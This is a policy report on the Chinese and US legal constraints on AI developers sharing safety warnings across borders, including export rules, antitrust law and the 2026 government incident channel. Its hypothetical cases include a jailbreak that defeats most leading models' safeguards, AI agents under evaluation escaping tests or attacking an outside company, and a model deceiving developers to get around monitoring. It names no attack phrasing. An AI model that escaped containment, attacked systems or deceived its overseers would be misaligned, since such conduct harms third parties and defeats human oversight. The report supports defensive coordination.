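Chinese officials regularly argue for more international cooperation on AI risks. CnAISDA's founding document calls for safety institutes worldwide to coordinate, and for early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. In July 2026, China's economic planning agency and other departments published a plan for AI cooperation that includes joint work on safety governance. The Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported that governments signed an agreement that same week to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

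China's domestic policy also gives it a reason to want early warnings from abroad about AI incidents. President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for systems that warn of technological risks and respond to emergencies. Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

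Some leading scientists go further than the officials. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on limits that AI should not cross. Other Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. The argument has some force, but the Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily read it as a demand for American technology.

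These proposals mostly concern governments and research institutes. A confidential exchange between companies would go beyond them and would have to fit reporting rules that Chinese authorities wrote for a different purpose.

### The 2021 rules on vulnerabilities

Three government bodies issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products in July 2021: MIIT, the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules apply to software as well as hardware, and took effect that September. Six articles matter most for a relay:

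- Article 5 requires companies to keep a channel open for reports of vulnerabilities, and to keep a log of those reports for at least six months.
- Article 6 encourages anyone who finds a vulnerability to tell the product's maker.
- Article 7 requires the maker to check and repair the flaw, file it with MIIT within two days, notify the supplier if a bought-in component is at fault, and warn customers who need to act.
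- Article 8 requires companies that run networks to check and repair flaws in their own systems.
- Article 9 restricts publication before a fix exists. It also forbids people who find or collect vulnerabilities to give undisclosed ones to anyone abroad except the product's maker.
- Article 10 requires anyone who sets up a platform for collecting vulnerabilities to register it with MIIT.

The Chinese end of a relay would probably count as such a platform if it accepted message A. It would then have to register with MIIT and keep logs of what it received, which would make it difficult to keep secrets from the ministry.

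The fines are modest for a large company. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) reports that a maker that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach causes serious harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The person in charge can also be fined. A much stronger threat is that a company that breaks the disclosure rules can lose its business licence.

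English-language accounts disagree about whether China's rules require developers to report flaws in other companies' products to the government. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Duan and Xie list reporting another company's flaw as something the rules encourage. Their reading is closer to the text, but a company that relied on it would be taking a risk. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported the Log4j flaw to them, although the flaw was in open-source software that Alibaba had not made.

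Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) must share reports with the police and CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC's partners can then access the reports through its database. Those partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a contractor with ties to military hacking.

The evidence that Chinese hackers then use these flaws is strong but partly indirect, and none of it concerns flaws in AI models. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Microsoft noticed Chinese groups using more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect and considered the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

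### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Message A describes a jailbreak, which is unlike most software flaws. An ordinary vulnerability lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as read another user's files. With a jailbreak, the software may be working as its engineers built it, but the model gives an answer it should have refused.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts do not fit the definition used in the main international catalogue of software flaws. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software, so it may prefer a narrow definition. Chinese regulators do not have to follow that definition. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, acknowledges that traditional management methods are hard to adapt to AI.

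The police seem to favour a broader view. National Business Daily (2026) reported that the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau published advice on 6 December 2026 telling companies to defend against "AI-specific vulnerabilities" as well as general ones. The advice was not a ruling on the 2021 rules, but after what happened to Alibaba Cloud, a cautious lawyer at a Chinese developer would probably advise reporting a serious jailbreak.

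Other flaws are easier to classify. If agents escape from a test through a hole in ordinary software, as OpenAI's did in July, the hole is clearly a vulnerability, regardless of what lawyers decide about the model.

### Reporting an incident within hours

Cybersecurity incidents are covered by separate rules, the CAC's reporting measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to companies that run networks in China or provide services through them. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the basic duty to report comes from older laws and that the measures set out the procedure.

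An incident is an event that harms networks, systems or data and has negative effects on the country, society or the economy. DLA Piper (2025) lists software defects among the possible causes, so damage by a company's own AI agents could qualify. A jailbreak would not qualify if it has harmed nobody.

Accounts of the deadlines differ. ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025) lists four hours for ordinary companies and one hour for operators of critical infrastructure. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) lists one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most serious. The shorter limits may partly apply to officials passing reports up to their superiors. Either way, the authorities could hear of a serious incident before the developer had written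 a warning for anyone else.

It is unclear under the measures whether harm to a company in France would count if AI agents in a Beijing laboratory attacked it. It is also unclear how much damage to the laboratory's own test network would make an escape reportable.

### State secrets, data exports and new AI rules

China's State Secrets Law prohibits sending state secrets abroad without approval, and these can include some scientific and technical information. A fault in an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to qualify, but one in a model built for the military might. The incident measures, as translated by CBL Translations, set out a separate procedure for incidents involving state secrets. A developer with government customers would therefore need a lawyer to check even a vague warning.

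Which data export rules apply depends on what the sender attaches. The State Council's *Network Data Security Management Regulations* grade data by the harm a leak could do to national security, the public interest, or people and organisations. Exporting data that the authorities consider important can require a security assessment, which would take far too long for an urgent warning. A few sentences on why agents misbehaved should cause no problem, but server logs might contain customers' personal information or details of sensitive systems, so leaving them out would avoid most of the difficulty.

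China still has no general AI law, although its planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). New rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect the same month, but they are too narrow to determine how developers may share safety warnings.

The state can also learn about a flaw through inspections. Providers of public chatbots must register with the CAC, and during 2026 police inspected registered models and services. The police bureau now wants companies to keep records of where data comes from and how they use it. It also warns that a safety policy may count against a company that cannot prove it followed the policy. Inspectors who ask for such records might find a foreign warning that the company had decided not to report.

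### If a Chinese developer finds the problem

Suppose testers at a Chinese developer discover that the phrasing in message A jailbreaks their own model and those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the developer must report it to MIIT within two days because its own product is affected. According to SESEC, the report must include the product's version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the extent of the harm. MIIT then informs the police and CNCERT/CC.

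The developer may still warn OpenAI about the flaw in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic about the flaw in Anthropic's models, because Article 9 allows people to contact a product's foreign maker. Sending the warning to an American relay would probably break the rule, because the relay makes neither product. Telling OpenAI that the same phrasing also defeats Anthropic's models might break it too.

The developer could get around this by writing separately to each American company about that company's own models. A relay might be able to forward the messages without reading them, though a lawyer would have to confirm that this counts as telling the maker. The relay's staff could not then check the flaw or combine the warning with others, and companies whose models the developer had not tested would hear nothing.

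Americans who receive a report of a flaw this way should assume that Chinese authorities already know about it. The warning is still useful, and the authorities' likely knowledge is a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Message B is easier to send. If the developer's agents broke into another company, the developer might have to report the incident to the CAC within hours, and a victim in China might have to report it too. If the agents used an unknown flaw in someone else's software, the developer should tell the maker and would be wise to tell MIIT. These duties don't stop the developer from telling an American company that the agents faced unsolvable tasks, or that long runs made the behaviour more likely. The developer might ask officials for permission anyway, because Chinese AI companies depend on the government's goodwill and a foreign competitor could leak the news.

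### If the warning comes from the United States

The two-day deadline also applies to flaws that a company learns about from others. In Mok's (2021) translation, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the maker's duty begins "upon discovering or being informed of" a vulnerability. If an American developer sends message A to Moonshot, and Moonshot's models have the flaw, Moonshot may have to report the flaw to MIIT within two days. Promising the sender confidentiality would not remove this duty.

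The filing would describe a flaw in Moonshot's model, but the phrasing that exploits it would also work on American models. The Ministry of State Security could then obtain a working attack on those models before their developers had fixed the flaw. Someone with that attack could, for example, get an American model to help with hacking requests it normally refuses.

The ministry is already interested in such models. In September 2026 its head, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not allege that anyone had used them against China. His concern may be entirely defensive, but an American company's lawyers would not want to rely on that assumption.

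An American sender could reduce the risk by describing the kind of safeguard that fails without including the attack's phrasing. Moonshot could report only what it knew, so its first filing to the ministry would not contain a working attack. But Moonshot's testers would then try to reproduce the flaw, since that is the purpose of the warning. Once they succeeded, Moonshot might have to add the details to its filing. A vague warning would give the Americans some time, perhaps only a few days.

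The sender could also wait until its own models were safe. But its American competitors might still have the flaw, and they would object if it gave the Chinese government a way to attack their products. The sender would probably warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum first and contact Chinese companies only after every member had repaired its models. Until then, Chinese open-weight models would remain exposed, along with the American products built on them.

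A Chinese company that received message B would probably have no immediate duty to report it, because the message describes someone else's incident and need not contain a vulnerability. If the company checked its own tests and found that agents had tried to escape, it would have to report an incident only if the attempts had caused enough harm. The authorities could still ask to see the message, or the company could volunteer it, but it would reveal little that could help anyone attack an American model.

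American developers would therefore be much more willing to send message B than message A. The relay could tell every sender in advance which authorities a recipient might have to notify, and how soon. It would have to give Chinese senders the same information about American recipients, since American agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use.

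## What does American law allow a developer to share with a Chinese one?

No American law specifically forbids an AI developer from warning a Chinese competitor about a safety problem. The clearest obstacle is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. Zhipu is on the list, but a Chinese developer that is not could probably receive message B, the warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside company, and a short version of message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards. Antitrust law and the fear of lawsuits are vaguer obstacles, but they may stop more warnings, because a company's lawyers can block a message even when no law forbids it.

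### When is a warning an export?

The Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using, maintaining or repairing an item. Emailing that information to someone abroad is an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules.

A bare statement that agents attacked another company is news about an event and probably isn't technology. Advice on how to change a test comes closer to being technology, because the regulations count prototype testing as part of development. A description of how to fix message A's flaw might count as information necessary for repair.

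Most technology can go to China without a licence. Exporters need one mainly for items on the Commerce Control List, which is unlikely to cover a description of a fault in an ordinary chatbot. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, but a warning does not need to include weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

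Attachments are riskier because a transcript in which testers got a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen might contain technology that needs an export licence for China. The export control list also covers some technology for hacking tools, but those entries make an exception for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The exception also covers telling organisations that coordinate repairs, which could include a relay. China's Article 9, by contrast, allows a company to tell only the product's maker.

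The export regulations do not apply to published information, such as a web page that anyone can read. A developer could therefore post message B online, where any Chinese company, including Zhipu, could read it. The rules restrict a company less when it publishes a jailbreak than when it emails the jailbreak privately to an engineer who can fix it.

The department can also impose new restrictions without much notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own employees. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the move and did not need to. BIS withdrew the requirement less than three weeks later, after assessing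 the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Although the letter covered the models and not warnings about them, a relay would have to ask its American members whether they had received similar letters, and the nationality of its own staff could suddenly matter.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, alleging that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. American companies now need a licence to send Zhipu anything the export regulations cover, including technology that isn't on the control list. The department reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

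These restrictions apply only to information going from the US to China. Hugging Face's staff could lawfully download Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and use it to examine the July attack on their systems. If they had found a serious flaw in the model, they could have published the technical details, but would have needed legal advice before emailing them to Zhipu. Zhipu could therefore send a warning to an American relay more easily than it could get a useful answer.

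BIS now lets companies release some less sensitive technology and software to listed firms while developing a standard, provided they intend to publish the standard. It added this allowance because American engineers had worried about breaking the rules at technical meetings that included Huawei. OpenAI and Zhipu could probably use the allowance to agree on a common form for warnings or a definition of an AI incident. They could not use it for message A, because a confidential warning is not a draft of a public standard.

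The list changes often, and the dispute over distillation could lead to more additions. A relay would have to check every recipient on the day it sent a warning, including whether the recipient was acting for a listed company.

### Would an intermediary abroad change anything?

Moving the relay to Singapore or Geneva would not remove the export problem, because American technology remains under the regulations when someone abroad passes it on (a "re-export"). If OpenAI gave technical details to a Singapore relay knowing that Zhipu would receive them, it would need a licence, just as it would to send them to Zhipu directly.

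Washington is also paying more attention to routes through other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centres that use advanced American chips may need a licence to provide significant computing power to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. The rule does not cover safety messages, but officials who have just closed one such route would probably be suspicious of a relay that seemed to open another.

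A foreign intermediary could help more if it did its own research. For example, a European laboratory might hear only that a certain type of safeguard was failing, then find the flaw through its own tests and write its own description. American rules might not cover that description, though this could depend on how much of it came from the American sender.

Some of the benefit doesn't require an export. American companies that already run copies of Moonshot's models would need their own warning, and an American developer could send them one without involving anyone in China.

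### Warnings, plans and prices

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold some agreements illegal, such as price-fixing, whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Safety warnings are fairly easy to defend under that rule. A company that receives message A can still decide whether and how to fix the flaw and when to release its next model. Its customers may get a safer product. Sharing future prices or release dates is much riskier, because competitors can use that information to stop competing.

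A developer could safely write that a certain phrasing gets around its filters. But if it added that it was holding back its next model until March, it would be revealing a commercial plan, and if the recipients then agreed to wait too, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. Message B carries the same risk if the sender explains what its agents did and then proposes that everyone pause their tests.

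Antitrust law applies to Chinese competitors much as it does to American ones. Including them in a sharing group might slightly reduce the antitrust risk, since excluded companies sometimes complain of a boycott.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) gives two related reasons why companies still hesitate. Antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case, so in-house lawyers can't just tell researchers to contact their counterparts whenever they find something. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. If a group of six American companies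 with its own antitrust safeguards is that careful, a relay with Chinese members would probably be even more careful.

The article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for new legislation, which gives them a reason to stress the uncertainty. Miller is less concerned, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Both may be right, because lawyers can take a week to approve a warning that is legal to share.

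### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Much of the alleged agreement was public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for cooperation on a slower pace, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably that day.

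*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories about the pressure not to slow down alone.

The case shows how a relay could create evidence for a similar lawsuit, although the case itself is not about safety warnings. If OpenAI sent message A through the relay and three competitors each delayed a release the following week, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to delay, even though each might only have been fixing the flaw. The relay could reduce this risk by rejecting any message that mentioned a release date or recommended a delay.

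Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies need not wait for one. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving what he called his personal opinion, urged people to be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar official reaction to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that large companies wanted to keep smaller ones out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

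For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust specialists considered what the law should do if competing companies agreed that safety required them to slow or coordinate their releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe work. The decision is a serious problem for companies that want to slow down together in the name of safety. It is less of a problem for a relay of warnings, because the developers can keep competing as hard as before and have no restriction on competition to justify.

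### A bill written with China in mind

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they shared information in good faith about certain AI security risks. They would have to prove that any other purpose for sharing it was insubstantial. Recipients would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

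Message B would probably qualify, because the listed risks include AI that substantially reduces a developer's ability to contain it. Message A would qualify if the flaw made models substantially more helpful to someone building a biological or cyber weapon, but a jailbreak that only produced rude jokes would not qualify.

It is harder to tell whether the defence would cover a warning to a Chinese company. The bill protects exchanges between "non-Federal entities", a term it takes from a 2015 cybersecurity law. The term includes private organisations but excludes those that a foreign government directs and controls. A private Chinese developer might therefore qualify, though its independence from the Chinese government would probably be disputed.

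But the first risk on the bill's list is that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company under their control, will steal, distil or develop AI in a way that threatens American security. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an exchange likely to increase the listed risks overall, and a prosecutor might argue that helping to fix a Chinese model would increase them. Supporters quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026) present the bill as protection against foreign adversaries and loss of control, which makes a reading that allows such help less likely.

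The bill would still help with the American half of a relay. OpenAI could pass a warning to an American intermediary with less fear of an antitrust claim, but the intermediary would then have to deal with the export rules separately.

### When must a company tell the authorities?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

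New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for large developers, 72 hours after they determine a qualifying incident has happened. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Federal securities rules also require public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

Congress may change the duties under state law. ArcaMax reported on a federal proposal that would override, for three years, state laws on AI model development. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would create federal oversight of frontier AI. Until Congress passes such a law, a relay should assume that the state deadlines apply.

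These duties depend on what happened, not on whether the company warned a competitor. A developer that sent message A would normally have nothing to report to California, because finding a jailbreak in testing harms nobody. Sending message B would not make a minor attack reportable, but it could help a regulator prove when the developer knew about an incident it should have reported.

The company that receives message B has no general duty to report someone else's incident, but it may have to report its own if it checks its records and finds that its agents caused serious harm. The Chinese rule is stricter, because another company's warning can start a two-day deadline for reporting a flaw. A lawyer would still want the relay's rules to state that a warning is not an official report.

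### Could someone use a warning in court?

An email to a competitor is rarely protected the way confidential legal advice is, so a plaintiff could usually obtain it. If a criminal used the flaw described in message A, the victim's lawyers could use the message to show that the sender had known about the flaw for weeks. The recipient might be in a worse position if it had read the warning and done nothing. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to receive warnings at all.

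Under American evidence rules, a plaintiff generally cannot use a company's later fix to prove that the company had been negligent. But courts often admit the investigation that led to the fix, and a warning sent through the relay may look more like an investigation than a repair. Removing the sender's name would hide the sender's identity from other members of the relay, but not from a court that ordered the relay to open its files.

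The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to companies that share information about ordinary cyber threats. If they share qualifying information for cybersecurity purposes, the Act exempts that sharing from antitrust law and blocks lawsuits over it, but it doesn't block lawsuits over the attack itself.

Message B might partly qualify. If agents had stolen passwords or used a hole in server software, the technical traces would fit the law well, but the lesson that unsolvable tasks encouraged the attack probably would not. Message A is a poor fit because a jailbreak can make a model give a forbidden answer without anyone breaking into a computer. Just Security concludes that the law does not cover the new AI risks. Senator Schiff's office, which is promoting the bill, also argues that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection.

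The 2015 law is also unreliable because Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it with short extensions, one of which ran only to 30 September 2026. ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had delayed a long-term renewal. A company would have to check that the protection was in force before relying on it for each message.

The law permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a lawyer could argue that it overrides the export rules for qualifying cyber information. Few companies would want to test that argument by sending the information to a Chinese developer like Zhipu.

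### What is banned, and what would settle the doubts

| What the developer wants to do | Legal position | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Send Zhipu unpublished technology | Banned without a licence | A licence, or a standing exception for safety warnings |
| Tell Zhipu in general terms that an incident happened | Probably allowed, but uncertain | A BIS opinion on whether the message counts as technology |
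| Send message A or B to an unlisted Chinese developer | Probably allowed if no attachment contains controlled technology | BIS guidance on AI safety warnings |
| Exchange warnings through a relay with competitors | Probably allowed | A letter from the Justice Department |
| Agree with competitors to delay releases | High risk of breaking antitrust law | New legislation, since guidance would not stop private lawsuits |
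| Stop plaintiffs from using a warning as evidence | No general protection | New legislation |

BIS has already made an exception of the kind a relay would need. After adding Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, BIS let companies tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products, and it kept a narrow version of that permission when the wider temporary licence ended in 2020. The permission concerned working networks and equipment, so it would not cover a jailbreak in a Zhipu model, but it is a precedent for letting companies warn a listed Chinese firm when an unrepaired flaw would put other people at risk.

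A similar permission for AI could allow a developer to describe the flaw and how to test whether it has been repaired, but not to share weights, training methods or dangerous transcripts. Officials would probably ask who else in China would read the warning, since a Chinese developer might have to file it with a ministry. The permission would therefore be easier to obtain for message B, or for message A after American companies had repaired their models.

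The relay could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan on antitrust grounds. In 2014 the department gave a favourable letter to CyberPoint, a security company that wanted to run a platform where members could share information about cyberattacks anonymously. The platform was quite similar to a relay, though it dealt with ordinary cybersecurity.

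Just Security objects that such letters often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The objection is weaker for a relay because its organisers could apply before it opened, with the message form and the ban on discussing release dates already written. They might also be able to register it as a joint research venture, which would limit successful plaintiffs to their actual losses rather than triple that amount. Lawyers would have to decide whether passing on warnings counts as research.

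The agencies could help by addressing AI safety warnings in their new guidelines, on which they began seeking comments in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include clear safe harbours for AI safety work. Such guidance would make a federal enforcement case less likely, but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

Solving the problem of evidence would require an act of Congress. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, estimated to cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those that let the hub share redacted reports would get better access to other companies' reports. The proposal is based partly on the American aviation system, in which NASA receives confidential safety reports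 because it does not punish anyone, unlike the aviation regulator.

Such a hub could reassure American senders, but its staff could also pass reports to other government departments. Chinese companies would have as much reason to worry about that as American companies have to worry about the ministries in Beijing. For a relay, Congress would do better to protect the warning. This protection would let a plaintiff sue over the harm and demand the company's ordinary records, but not use its warning to a competitor as proof of fault.

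## Does the government incident channel agreed in 2026 make a company relay unnecessary?

The government channel does not replace a company relay, judging by what the two governments have published. They agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to AI incidents, but they have not explained what would justify an alert, who would send and receive it, or what should happen next. Even a well-run channel would be a poor fit for message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards, because that flaw has not yet harmed anybody. The channel could carry part of message B, the warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside company.

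### From Beijing to Washington

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman discussed the plan on 19 May. The two governments had held no official talks on AI for two years, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

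The previous talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had not gone especially well. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mostly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security. The Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

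Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the new talks to start within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took four months to start. In the meantime, he threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Outsiders did not expect much from the first meeting. One consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides might try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model".

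In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent made a more specific proposal to Chinese officials for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet answered.

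Late on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese government published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese statement put it in November. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

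The two presidents apparently agreed to have an incident channel before their officials had designed one. Neither government described how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something Washington would propose.

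Bessent gave a slightly fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them.

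### Did the November round take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had also not announced a separate date for the next round of the dialogue.

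The summit does not seem to have settled any of this. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence. The account does not mention the incident channel. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip, but it does not mention the channel either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) may be describing the same military agreement in broader terms.

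There seems to be no public account of a separate November round. Officials may have held one in private, or they may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the round. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents' next chance to announce something is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

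### What IAPS would build

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has published two proposals that would fill most of these gaps. In the first, Karson and Koh recommend a small, formal channel for urgent AI incidents. They define an incident more narrowly than the OECD does, as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires an urgent, organised, large-scale response. Their examples include stolen model weights spreading around the world and a hijacked AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries.

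Neither government would have to send anything through the channel. It would carry technical facts about risks that both countries share, such as accidents and misuse by criminals. Officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would deal with clearly hostile acts by the other state elsewhere. Between emergencies they would exchange routine messages to keep staff in practice.

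Three tiers would govern when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. Karson and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, but they prefer "notification" because "reporting" sounds like a legal duty. They also suggest that the two sides adapt existing reporting formats instead of inventing new ones.

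Karson and Koh want civilians to run the channel because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the CAC, the internet regulator, which has technical knowledge the diplomats lack.

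The Treasury leads the actual talks for the United States, and China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Both bodies are civilian and could bring in experts from CAISI and the CAC, but trade negotiators are an odd choice to receive reports that AI agents have escaped from a laboratory.

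The second proposal is for a standing dialogue. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

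The fourth function would help determine what happens after an alert. Godek and Elmgren modelled the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from it that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

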